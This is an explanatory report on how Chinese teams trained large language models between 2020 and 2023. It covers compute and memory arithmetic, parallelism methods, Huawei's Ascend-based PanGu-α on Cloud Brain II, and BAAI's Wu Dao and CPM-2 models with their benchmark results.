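# Chinese large-model training on national supercomputers and domestic clusters, 2020 to 2023

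## What did it take to train a large language model in 2020, and who in China could try?

Between 2020 and 2023, Chinese laboratories and companies trained AI models of a size that few organisations had attempted. Some teams used Huawei's Ascend processors, others used a Sunway supercomputer with Chinese chips, and many used clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) from the American firm Nvidia. The best-known projects are the language model PanGu-α, the Wu Dao family of models, the BaGuaLu training system and the Fire-Flyer clusters that DeepSeek later used. US export controls reduced the supply of advanced chips from October 2022, so these projects are the main evidence of what China could train before and just after the controls.

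Chinese teams set out to match GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI published in May 2020. It predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave GPT-3 175 billion parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and trained it on 300 billion tokens from the web, books and Wikipedia. A user could give it a new task by writing a few examples into the prompt, with no further training. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 86.4% this way, 18 points above the previous best.

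GPT-3 became a target mainly because a laboratory with enough processors could reasonably expect to build a similar model. Earlier that year, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had reported that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and computation grow. Doubling the parameters cuts the error by only about 5%, but the gain held over many doublings. GPT-3 extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude of computation with only slight departures.

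### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S, is a speed: operations per second.) For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, adding four more. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, in which the model compares tokens with one another. Brown and colleagues put that at under 10% of the total for the models they analysed.

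Training GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A machine that sustained one petaFLOPS (10^15 operations a second) would need ten years. The number of tokens matters as much as the number of parameters, though headlines may give only the parameters. A model as large as GPT-3 trained on a tenth of the tokens takes a tenth of the compute.

No single processor could train GPT-3 in a useful time. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated that training would take 288 years on one Nvidia V100, the GPU that OpenAI used, or 34 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's newer A100s. OpenAI did not publish how many V100s it used, only that they were part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

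The 34-day figure is based on measured speed, which is well below the A100's theoretical peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Narayanan and colleagues measured 140 trillion per A100 when training a model of GPT-3's size, a utilisation of 45%. Across ten model sizes, utilisation ranged from 43% to 52%.

Even the 45% figure depends on which operations are counted. To save memory, their software discarded intermediate results and ran the forward pass a second time, which raises the 6 in the estimate to 8. Counting only the six operations that the model strictly needs lowers 45% to about 34%. Many later reports use this stricter measure, called model FLOPs utilisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on that basis for a run on Nvidia's B300 GPUs, so low figures are not limited to 2020. Readers can expect training to reach at most half of a cluster's claimed peak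 speed.

### Fitting the model into memory

Besides taking a long time to train, GPT-3 was too large for any single processor's memory. Training stores several numbers for each parameter. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) adds them up for mixed-precision training with Adam, the most common optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters). Mixed precision does most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, which are fast and compact, and keeps values sensitive to rounding in 32 bits. The right-hand column applies this count to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

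| Kept in memory | Bytes per parameter | At GPT-3's size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 350 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 350 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 700 GB |
| Adam's running average of the gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 700 GB |
| Adam's running variance of the gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 700 GB |
| Total | 16 | 2,800 GB |

The gradients are the corrections that the backward pass computes, one for each parameter. Many networks need the master copy, even though it looks wasteful. In one experiment in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), updating the 16-bit weights directly reduced accuracy by 80% in relative terms, while updating a 32-bit copy matched full 32-bit training.

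Holding those 2,800 GB would take about 88 V100s with 32 GB of memory each. Intermediate results also need memory, which Rajbhandari and colleagues put at around 60 GB for a 100-billion-parameter model, even with recomputation to reduce storage. OpenAI's own total may have been lower than the table's, since the GPT-3 paper credits one of its contributors with memory savings for training fully in 16 bits, but it would still have filled dozens of GPUs.

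Memory limits how large a model a machine can hold, but a model that fits in memory may still take too long to train. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes, which 1,024 V100s with 16 GB each could hold. They also estimated that training such a model on hardware of that class could take more than a year, so they aimed their software at models a tenth of the size. Several of the Chinese projects announced parameter counts in the trillions, which leaves open whether their machines could train models of that size in a practical amount of time.

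### Splitting the work

Engineers had a handful of ways to spread a model over many processors, and large runs combined them.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide training among processors. Every processor holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. After each step, the processors sum their gradients and each receives the total, so that all the copies change in the same way. This operation is called an all-reduce. In the common ring version, each of N processors sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). A model with a billion parameters has 2 GB of 16-bit gradients, so with many processors, each sends nearly 4 GB and receives as much at every step, and adding more barely changes that amount. Chinese engineers were early to this technique. *Horovod* (2018),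 a widely used training library from the ride-hailing company Uber, started from a draft implementation by the Chinese search company Baidu.

Plain data parallelism fails once a single processor can't hold all of the model's weights, gradients and optimizer values. On 32 GB GPUs that happened at about 1.4 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. ZeRO, the method of Rajbhandari and colleagues, stores only a slice of these values on each processor and fetches the rest when needed. The alternative, model parallelism, splits the model itself and comes in two forms.

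Tensor parallelism splits the large matrices within each layer across several processors, so that each computes part of a multiplication. The processors must then combine their partial results, with two all-reduces per layer on the forward pass and two on the backward pass. This works well inside one server, where fast links join the GPUs, but can be extremely slow between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues split a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, each V100 ran at less than 5% of its peak.

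Pipeline parallelism divides the model into stages, each a run of consecutive layers handled by one group of processors, which passes its results to the next group. This needs much less communication, but processors sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With p stages and a batch split into m small pieces, the idle time is (p − 1)/m of the useful time. With eight stages, that is 88% for eight pieces and 11% for 64.

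Narayanan and colleagues combined tensor parallelism inside each server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and data parallelism across copies of the model. For a model of GPT-3's size, they spread each copy over 96 GPUs. Four copies, on 384 GPUs, would process 300 billion tokens in 84 days, and sixteen copies, on 1,536 GPUs, would take 23 days. They published the software, so by the spring of 2021 any team with Nvidia GPUs and a good network could start from working code, while a team using Ascend or Sunway chips had to write its own equivalent.

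### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

GPT-3 is a dense model. The other design in use in 2020 was the mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which replaces some of the network's layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only one or two of them. *GShard* (2020), published a month after GPT-3, did this in every other layer of a translation model, with up to two experts per token.

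*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) cut the number of experts per token to one. A small component called the router scores every expert for a given token, turns the scores into probabilities, and sends the token to the most probable expert. It then multiplies that expert's output by the probability, which lets training improve the router too. Each expert can take a fixed number of tokens, equal to the number of tokens in the batch divided by the number of experts, plus some slack. With 1,024 tokens, 8 experts and 25% slack, the limit is 160 tokens per expert. Tokens beyond this limit skip the layer, so training adds a penalty for uneven routing. In the paper's experiments, typically under 1% of tokens exceeded the limit.

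Adding experts therefore adds parameters while the arithmetic per token stays nearly the same. The extra parameters still help. Fedus and colleagues reached a given quality up to seven times faster than with a dense model that used the same compute per token. But training compute no longer rises with the total number of parameters, so the estimate from the last section holds only if one counts the active parameters, those that each token passes through. A hypothetical MoE model with a trillion parameters, 10 billion of them active, trained on 300 billion tokens would have nearly six times GPT-3's parameters but need about a seventeenth of its training compute.

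An MoE model needs a good network and enough memory to hold all its experts, including the idle ones. The experts sit on different processors, so at each MoE layer every processor has to send a different set of tokens to every other, a step called an all-to-all. A machine with a lot of memory, fast links and rather slow arithmetic is therefore best suited to this kind of model.

### Who in China had the machines and the money

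In 2020 China had plenty of computing power in its national supercomputing centres. Central, provincial and city governments had paid for the best-known machines, Tianhe-2A in Guangzhou and Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi. Both were designed for scientific simulations of things like weather, materials or nuclear physics, which need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors build up over a long calculation. Language models instead need vast amounts of low-precision arithmetic. An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, judged both machines unsuitable for deep learning because they do not support 16-bit arithmetic. The BaGuaLu team used a newer Sunway machine. The centres did have very good networks and long experience running one job across thousands of processors.

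Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen had, or would soon have, a machine capable of training a large language model. The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen set up the laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a German research institute on China. They also funded it, according to IMR Media's *Peng Cheng Laboratory Cyber Range*. The laboratory's cluster, Cloud Brain II, was a joint project with Huawei, whose Ascend chips are specialised for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. When the machine moved into its industrial park in September 2020, its target was up to 1,000 petaFLOPS, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* (2020). If that means 16-bit operations, as is usual for AI clusters, a machine running at 1,000 petaFLOPS could complete GPT-3's training computation in under four days at full speed, or about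 eleven at 34% utilisation.

That was a hoped-for peak on new chips with immature software, and nobody had yet trained a model of this size on them. But the laboratory clearly intended to support large-model pre-training. Slides by its director, *Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud Brain* (Gao, 2020), list enough computing power for it as the first thing the laboratory planned to offer, along with data and open-source models.

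Huawei had more at stake than a supplier usually does. Its main businesses, telecommunications equipment and phones, provided most of the funding for its Ascend chips. A famous model trained on Ascend would be excellent advertising for the chips, and Huawei had its own researchers to help build one. As late as 2024, An and colleagues, who were Nvidia customers, rated the software for Ascend and other specialised chips as less mature than Nvidia's.

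The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) at first funded researchers more than computers. The science ministry and the Beijing city government established it in November 2018, with support from Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020). The government gave it funding and data. BAAI planned to support 100 scientists a year until 2021, at more than 500,000 yuan each (about $75,000), according to Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019). By January 2020 it had chosen 65, all but four of them from universities and research institutes. Supporting 100 would cost more than 50 million yuan a year, enough for a strong research network, but the network would still need a source of processors.

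The big internet companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had private GPU clusters, which they paid for with income from advertising, online shopping and games. They could have afforded to train a model like GPT-3, but it is less clear whether they had the right machines in 2020. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, told an interviewer that demand for computing at the cloud companies had been scattered, and that some of them built for large-scale training only in 2022, when developers of self-driving cars began to pay for it. Liang was a competitor, and he qualified the remark with "as far as I know". The interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023), also cites a count by the Chinese business press of no more than five companies in China with over 10,000 GPUs, even in May 2023.

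High-Flyer, one of the five, trades shares by computer and managed about 100 billion yuan in 2021. It paid for its GPUs from its own research budget, with no state laboratory or outside investor involved. The first Fire-Flyer cluster had 1,100 GPUs and cost 200 million yuan, and the second had about 10,000 A100s and cost 1 billion yuan. Baptista, a journalist who relied on the company's website and posts, dates the clusters to 2020 and 2021.

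At 100,000 yuan per GPU, including network and servers, the 1,024 A100s in the 34-day estimate for GPT-3 would have cost roughly 100 million yuan. High-Flyer economised on its servers, and An and colleagues put Nvidia's standard design at about twice the price, so 200 million is the safer figure. Every company named here could have afforded that, and so could a city government, but fewer saw a reason to spend it. Liang said that GPT-3 had made the need for a lot of computing power obvious, but that most people still could not understand why High-Flyer was building its second cluster in 2021.

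## How was PanGu-α trained on Huawei's Ascend processors?

Peng Cheng Laboratory, Huawei and Peking University trained three Chinese language models, which Zeng, Ren and colleagues presented in *PanGu-α* in April 2021. The models have 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters, and the largest, known as the 200B model, is slightly bigger than GPT-3. Huawei supplied the Ascend processors and the software that divided the work among them. The team showed that this equipment could hold and train a model of GPT-3's size, but they trained the 200B model on only about 40 billion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3. They published benchmark scores only for the two smaller models.

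### The Ascend 910

Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, calling it the most powerful AI processor in the world. The Taiwanese firm TSMC made the chip until US rules cut Huawei off in 2020. It has 32 cores, each with a unit that multiplies two 16-by-16 blocks of numbers in one clock cycle. That takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, according to *DaVinci*, Huawei's slides on the design (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019). At about a billion cycles a second, the 32 cores perform 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 256 teraFLOPS. This is about twice the speed of Nvidia's V100, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, and four-fifths that of Nvidia's A100. The chip draws at most 310 watts, according to Huawei (2019).

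Ascend's matrix units cannot multiply 32-bit numbers directly, according to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on working around that limit. The limit matters a great deal for scientific simulation but much less for language models, because mixed-precision training does nearly all its multiplication in 16 bits.

Each processor has 32 GB of fast memory, according to Huawei (2020), as much as the larger version of the V100. The memory delivers 1.2 terabytes a second, compared with about 2 for the A100, so an Ascend 910 has to do more arithmetic on each byte it fetches to avoid idling. The problem is far worse when the data come from another processor. Three ports of 240 gigabits a second link the chip to its neighbours, and a 100-gigabit port links it to the rest of the cluster. For planning purposes, Liao and colleagues put the usable bandwidth at about 50 GB a second within a server and 10 GB a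 second between servers. The right-hand column below divides 256 teraFLOPS by each bandwidth.

| Where the data come from | Bandwidth | Operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy |
|---|---|---|
| The processor's own memory | 1,200 GB/s | about 210 |
| Another processor in the same server | about 50 GB/s | about 5,100 |
| A processor in another server | about 10 GB/s | about 25,600 |

Splitting a model between servers was "severely bandwidth constrained", according to the slides. Much of the engineering behind PanGu-α went into keeping traffic off the slow links between them.

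### Cloud Brain II

Peng Cheng Laboratory's cluster has 512 servers with eight Ascend 910s each, 4,096 in all. Their combined peak is 1.05 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, just above the 1,000 petaFLOPS that had been the machine's target in 2020. Gao's slides, which include results from as late as June 2021, list several changes to Huawei's standard design. The laboratory replaced the two Intel-type CPUs in each server with four of Huawei's own Kunpeng CPUs. It also upgraded the data network from two 25-gigabit links to two 100-gigabit links, and doubled the capacity of the network between servers relative to the traffic the servers could generate.

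The cluster did well in MLPerf, an industry contest that measures how quickly machines train standard models. With 1,024 Ascend processors, it trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, in 0.65 minutes, while the same number of A100s took 0.58. With 256 Ascends, it trained the language model BERT in 2.69 minutes. The slides compare this with 3.36 minutes for A100s, though Nvidia's time came from an earlier round of the contest. These are good results for a chip less than two years old. But both models fit on a single processor, so the contest mostly tested data parallelism, which is not enough to train a 207-billion-parameter model.

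### Five techniques in one framework

MindSpore is Huawei's counterpart to PyTorch and TensorFlow, the American frameworks that most researchers use to write and train neural networks. Its Auto-parallel module combined five techniques to train PanGu-α. The team described all five as dimensions of parallelism, although one of them only saves memory.

Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism work as they do on Nvidia clusters. The programmer assigns each layer to a pipeline stage, and MindSpore adds the instructions for sending results from one stage to the next.

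**Operator-level model parallelism** is MindSpore's name for tensor parallelism. An operator is a single step of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the framework cuts its matrices into slices. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, four processors multiply a matrix of text data by a matrix of weights. The programmer cuts the data into a top and a bottom half and the weights into a left and a right half. Each processor multiplies one of the four pairings to compute a quarter of the answer, without communicating with the others.

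The input to the next multiplication is split by columns across the processors, and each number in the output is a sum over all the columns. Each processor can compute only part of each sum, so the processors add their partial results together with an all-reduce. They do this twice per layer in the forward pass, first at the end of the attention step and then at the end of the feed-forward step.

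**Optimizer parallelism** uses the idea behind ZeRO to split the optimizer values among processors that hold the same slice of the model. When sixteen processors hold the same slice, each stores and updates only a sixteenth of those values.

Rematerialisation saves memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. The PanGu-α team applied it within each layer, which limited the extra computation. Narayanan and colleagues' software also used rematerialisation.

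The module is less automatic than its name suggests. A programmer writes the model as if for one processor and adds a short note to each operator on how to split it. MindSpore uses these notes to work out where the processors need to communicate. If one operator's output is split differently from the next one's input, it also searches for the most efficient way to rearrange the data. This saves a lot of error-prone work, but people still had to choose the splits, and Zeng and colleagues listed as future work a program to search for good ones. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the documentation for the released code, nonetheless describes MindSpore as the first framework with "fully automatic parallelism".

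### Dividing the 200B model

The team chose where to run each form of parallelism based on the bandwidth between processors. Operator-level parallelism requires the most frequent communication, so the team confined it to the eight processors inside a server. They placed pipeline stages on different servers in the same rack and separate copies of the model on separate racks. Narayanan and colleagues arrived at the same order for Nvidia clusters at about the same time.

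The 200B model has 64 layers, which the team divided as follows.

| Unit | How the team divided it | What each part occupies | Parameters in each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 16 copies of the model | 16 servers (128 processors) | 207 billion |
| One copy | 16 stages of 4 layers | 1 server (8 processors) | about 13 billion |
| One stage | 8 slices of each large matrix | 1 processor | about 1.6 billion |

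Training used 16 copies of the model, each divided into 16 stages, with every stage split into 8 slices. This required 2,048 processors, half of Cloud Brain II. Each layer represents a token as 16,384 numbers, so the matrix that produces the attention queries has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns. Splitting the columns into eight slices gives each processor 2,048 of them. The layer's 128 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, are also split eight ways, so each processor handles 16.

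At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, one copy of the model would need 3.3 terabytes, or about 26 GB on each of its 128 processors. That would leave only 6 GB per processor for intermediate results, which might have been enough. Optimizer parallelism reduces each processor's share to about 8 GB by spreading the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages, which take 12 of the 16 bytes, over the sixteen copies of the model.

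Training used sequences of 1,024 tokens, so for each sequence, each layer passed an estimated 34 MB of 16-bit numbers to the next. During the forward pass, the eight processors of a stage carried out eight all-reduces of that size, two for each of their four layers, then sent the result to the next server once. Operator-level parallelism between servers would have sent all eight all-reduces over links a fifth as fast.

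The gradients are much larger, about 3.2 GB for each processor. To sum them across sixteen copies of the model, each processor sends roughly 6 GB, which takes 0.6 seconds at 10 GB a second. But this happens only once per step, and it can begin while the backward pass is still computing gradients for earlier layers. Zeng and colleagues gave this overlap as the reason for placing the copies in different racks, which were connected by the slowest links.

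The layout's weak point is its long pipeline, which leaves processors idle for part of each step. With sixteen stages, the idle time is 15/m of the useful time, where m is the number of micro-batches each copy of the model processes per step. Keeping the idle time near 10% of the useful time would take about 150 micro-batches per copy. The team did not publish m, its measured speed or the length of the run, so outsiders cannot calculate the utilisation.

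PanGu-α is a dense model that mostly follows GPT-3, which predicts the next token from the output of its last ordinary layer. PanGu-α adds another attention layer on top, called the query layer, which attends to that output using a learned embedding of the next token's position. The team reported no comparison with a model that lacked the query layer, so its benefit is unknown.

### From 80 terabytes of text to 1.1

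In 2021, the largest Chinese text collection that Zeng and colleagues knew of held about 300 GB, which was less than they wanted. They gathered nearly 80 TB of raw material, mainly pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and reduced it to 1.1 TB.

The team first applied simple rules. It dropped web pages with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60% Chinese characters, removed advertisements, menus and repeated paragraphs, and converted traditional characters to simplified ones. It then applied three filters. The first removed any document containing more than three of 724 "sensitive words" from a list the team compiled by hand. The second was a spam classifier that used 10,000 junk documents picked out by the team as examples. The third scored the quality of each document, following OpenAI's method for GPT-3.

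The last step removed near-duplicates from different sources. A standard tool took over eight hours on less than 200 MB, so the team wrote its own, which processed 500 GB in three and a half hours. The team chose filter thresholds by having people read samples after each round and by training a 350-million-parameter model on 30 GB of the filtered data to see how well it predicted high-quality text.

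The 200B model drew on about 1 terabyte of the processed text, or roughly 259 billion tokens. The two smaller models used a 100 GB selection of about 26 billion tokens, with a very different mix of sources.

| Source | Clean text | Share of the 200B model's training mix | Share for the 2.6B and 13B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 715 GB | 63% | 10% |
| E-books | 299 GB | 12% | 18% |
| News | 36 GB | 8% | 22% |
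| Public datasets | 28 GB | 10% | 28% |
| Encyclopedias | 22 GB | 7% | 23% |

These figures are the amounts of text available, and training may use only part of a collection or repeat it several times. The 2.6B model trained for 70,000 steps on 512 processors, and the 13B model for 84,000 steps on 1,024. Zeng and colleagues plotted the number of tokens used to train each model on a chart of training error, but did not state the totals in the text.

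### How far the 200B run got

The usual training figure for the 200B model is 40 billion tokens, about 15% of its text collection. VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* reported this figure within days and called the model "comparatively undertrained". Clark (2021) also noted in *Import AI 247*, an AI research newsletter, that the run used far fewer tokens than OpenAI's.

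One table in the original paper conflicts with the usual figure of 40 billion training tokens for the 200B model. It lists how many times the model went through each source, such as 0.85 times for Common Crawl and 3.65 for the public datasets. Multiplying these numbers by the size of each source gives about 318 billion tokens. But they are also inconsistent with the sampling shares in the same table, since they would make the public datasets 30% of the training text instead of 10%. They may describe a longer run that the team had planned, or they may be wrong. The 40 billion figure is more credible because the training error was still falling at the end for all three models, which Zeng and colleagues called "still under-trained".

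The PanGu-α team reported that the 200B model's training run took 260,000 steps and that halfway through they cut it from 2,048 processors to 1,024 to free the rest for other experiments. They did not say how long they had meant to train the model or why they stopped. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, wrote that the team "stopped training" after 40 billion tokens, and cited this as evidence that a shortage of computing power held back some Chinese models.

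The cluster's peak speed was high enough to train PanGu-α on far more than 40 billion tokens. Training the 200B model on that many tokens takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-3's total. If 2,048 Ascends had reached 34% utilisation, as Narayanan and colleagues did with A100s, they could have trained it on 300 billion tokens in about 24 days. So either the Ascends ran well below that level, or the laboratory did not want to give one model half its machine for a month. The move to 1,024 processors suggests that other projects needed the machine. Utilisation may also have been low, because 40 billion tokens over 260,000 steps is about 150 sequences per step, or only nine or ten for each of the model's sixteen copies. A sixteen-stage pipeline processing so few sequences would be idle about 60% of the time. This inference is rough, since it assumes the same batch size and layout throughout,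 but it would explain the small number of training tokens.

### What the tests measured

The team mainly compared PanGu-α with CPM, a Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters that Tsinghua University and BAAI had released in December 2020. They used the PanGu-α model of the same size and tested both on 16 Chinese tasks, first with no worked examples in the prompt, then with one, and then with several. Neither model had any extra training for the tasks.

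The team scored some tasks by comparing the model's written answer with the correct one. For the others, the team put each possible answer into a sentence and chose the sentence the model predicted best. This second method needs more computation as the number of possible answers grows, so for two classification tasks, with 15 and 119 categories, the team offered only the correct category and three wrong ones picked at random. The resulting scores are much higher than they would be with all the categories, and are not comparable with results from elsewhere.

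The table gives selected results with several examples in the prompt. The first row is an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, and the other rows are percentages correct.

| Task | Score from guessing | CPM 2.6B | PanGu-α 2.6B | PanGu-α 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a passage (CMRC2018) | near 0 | 14.6 | 23.2 | 29.2 |
| Supply a missing word (CMRC2017) | near 0 | 23.5 | 36.3 | 37.9 |
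| Choose the right idiom from ten (CHID) | 10 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or neither (CMNLI) | 33 | 49.3 | 51.2 | 46.2 |
| Choose the topic of a news item from four (TNEWS) | 25 | 70.2 | 63.6 | 65.2 |
| Decide whether keywords match a scientific abstract (CSL) | 50 | 50.5 | 52.0 | 55.7 |

PanGu-α 2.6B beat CPM on 11 of the 16 tasks with no examples, on 12 with one example and on 13 with several. Zeng and colleagues reported 14 wins with several examples, but their own scores and the count in Gao's slides both give 13. PanGu-α's lead was clearest on tasks where the model had to write the answer, at about 6 points on average. CPM was better at classifying news and app descriptions. The team suggested that the difference came mainly from the training data, which seems right, since the models are the same size.

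Some of PanGu-α's wins over CPM are weaker than they look. On AFQMC, a test of whether two customer questions mean the same thing, PanGu-α won by 69% to 38%. But CPM had scored 66% with no examples, so most of that gap comes from CPM getting worse when given some. On WebQA, a test of factual knowledge, the paper reports 4% exact answers for CPM and 24% for PanGu-α. Gao's slides later listed CPM at 13%, which cuts the lead roughly in half. PanGu-α may also have seen test material, because the public datasets in its training text included DuReader, one of the reading tests. The team had removed the answers, but the passages may still have helped.

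When given several examples, the 13B model beat the 2.6B model on 13 of the 16 tasks, and by about 3 points on average. This is the cleanest evidence in the paper that size helped, because both models learned from the same 100 GB collection. However, the larger model was worse at judging whether one sentence implies another, as the table shows. Neither model was good at the harder tasks. On CMRC2018, the 13B model gave exactly the right answer less than 10% of the time.

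There are no task scores for the 200B model, but the team measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity on held-out text was 19.3 for the 2.6B model, 17.7 for the 13B and 15.6 for the 200B. The largest model had an advantage apart from its size, because the held-out text came from Common Crawl, which made up 63% of its training mix and only 10% of the others'.

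The remaining evidence is samples of PanGu-α's writing. Zeng and colleagues reported that people would accept about 90% of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories, but did not say who judged them or how. They found some of its longer answers irrelevant, repetitive or illogical. In one published example, the model was asked how to train a cat. It recommended finding the cat a good owner, then went off topic to discuss brushing the cat's teeth and choosing litter.

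### The released weights

The team published its training code, with settings for all three model sizes, under a licence that permits commercial use. Peng Cheng Laboratory's documentation has download entries for the weights of the 2.6B and 13B models. The 200B entry has no file and lists the size only as terabytes. According to a note, running the 200B model is slow and laborious, and the team was still evaluating it. The model needs 64 Ascend processors to run, compared with eight for the smaller two.

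Other accounts from the same team describe PanGu-α as more open. Gao's slides mark both the 200B and 13B models as open. *Pengcheng-PanGu* (2022), a follow-up article by Zeng, Su and colleagues, describes the 200B model as fully open source in its Chinese abstract and adds that the training method scales efficiently to 4,096 processors. In practice, outsiders could download and test only the two smaller models, and had to rely on the team's account of the 200B. Huawei later used PanGu-α's parameters as the starting point for *PanGu-Σ* (2023), a trillion-parameter MoE model.

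## What was Wu Dao, and which machines trained it?

Wu Dao (roughly "enlightenment") was a research programme at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) that produced several large models in 2020 and 2021. Many accounts treat it as one model because BAAI gave Wu Dao 2.0 a single headline figure of 1.75 trillion parameters in June 2021. The Wu Dao language and image models with detailed papers are far smaller, and their teams trained them on GPUs. BAAI published no paper on the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, and it is still unclear which machine trained it.

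### Four branches and two launches

Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and BAAI's academic vice-president, led a team of more than 100 researchers from Tsinghua and other Beijing institutions. BAAI launched Wu Dao 1.0 on 20 March 2021 with four branches, which the AI news site Synced (2021) described a few days later. The right-hand column below shows how each branch had developed by the summer, mostly according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*.

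| Branch | Purpose | March 2021 | Summer 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen Yuan | Chinese and English text | CPM, 2.6 billion parameters | CPM-2, 11 billion, and an MoE version with 198 billion |
| Wen Lan | Matching pictures with text | BriVL, 1 billion parameters, 50 million image-text pairs | 650 million pairs |
| Wen Hui | Reasoning and generation | GLM, 11.3 billion parameters | A new GLM, the image generator CogView and the 1.75-trillion-parameter model |
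| Wen Su | Proteins and genes | A model based on Google's BERT | Prediction of protein structures |

Wen Yuan grew out of CPM, the main model that PanGu-α's team compared with its own. *CPM* (2020) ended with plans for more data, more languages and a larger model. Wen Lan's BriVL converts pictures and sentences into points in a shared space, so a search can find the picture closest to a sentence. Training moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs farther apart.

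GLM, short for General Language Model, is trained on text with stretches removed, which it learns to fill in one token at a time. It was designed to combine BERT's ability to read a whole passage at once with GPT's ability to generate text.

BAAI made generous claims for these models. It reported that Wen Yuan, with 2.6 billion parameters, matched GPT-3 on 20 Chinese tasks. But GPT-3 was trained mostly on English text, so matching it in Chinese was much easier than matching it in English.

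BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual conference on 1 June. According to the developer site SegmentFault, it also presented a data collection with 3 TB of Chinese text, 90 TB of combined image and text data and 181 GB of dialogue. Hua (2021) reported in *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* that Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman, compared large models to power plants that turn data into intelligence for other people's applications. BAAI expected a few very large models to supply everyone else, which helps to explain why it cared so much about size.

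### CPM-2

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) set out in *CPM-2* to make large models cheaper to train and use. They had 2.3 TB of cleaned Chinese text and 300 GB of English, more than twice as much as PanGu-α's team had. They trained in three stages, each starting from the weights of the one before. They trained the model first on Chinese text alone, then on one part English to two parts Chinese, a ratio that kept it from losing its ability in Chinese. In the last stage, they copied the model several times to create the experts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) version.

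The MoE model's 32 experts can account for its size. If the feed-forward layers hold about 6 of the dense model's 11 billion parameters, 32 copies of them hold about 193 billion, and the remaining 5 billion bring the total to 198 billion. Each token goes to only one expert per layer, so it uses at most 11 billion parameters. The MoE model is larger than GPT-3 but does at most about a sixteenth of the arithmetic per token.

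Its gate, the component that assigns tokens to experts, uses a fixed random projection rather than a learned one. This projection tends to send similar tokens to the same expert. The team expected this to work because the dense model had already learned to represent similar tokens in similar ways.

The paper compares the dense CPM-2 with mT5-XXL, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, after further training on each task.

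| Task | mT5-XXL | CPM-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems (Math23K), % correct | 61.6 | 69.4 |
| English-to-Chinese translation (WMT20), BLEU score | 24.0 | 26.2 |
| Matching a classical poem to a modern paraphrase (CCPM), % correct | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Judging whether two questions mean the same (LCQMC), % correct | 88.3 | 89.2 |
| Reading comprehension (C³), % correct | 86.4 | 86.1 |

CPM-2 and mT5-XXL differed little except in maths, and mT5-XXL was slightly ahead on reading comprehension. Google had also trained mT5 on about 100 languages, while CPM-2 covered only two. PanGu-α would have been a better comparison, but Zhang and colleagues could not get the weights of the 200B model. They reported no task scores for the 198-billion-parameter version of CPM-2.

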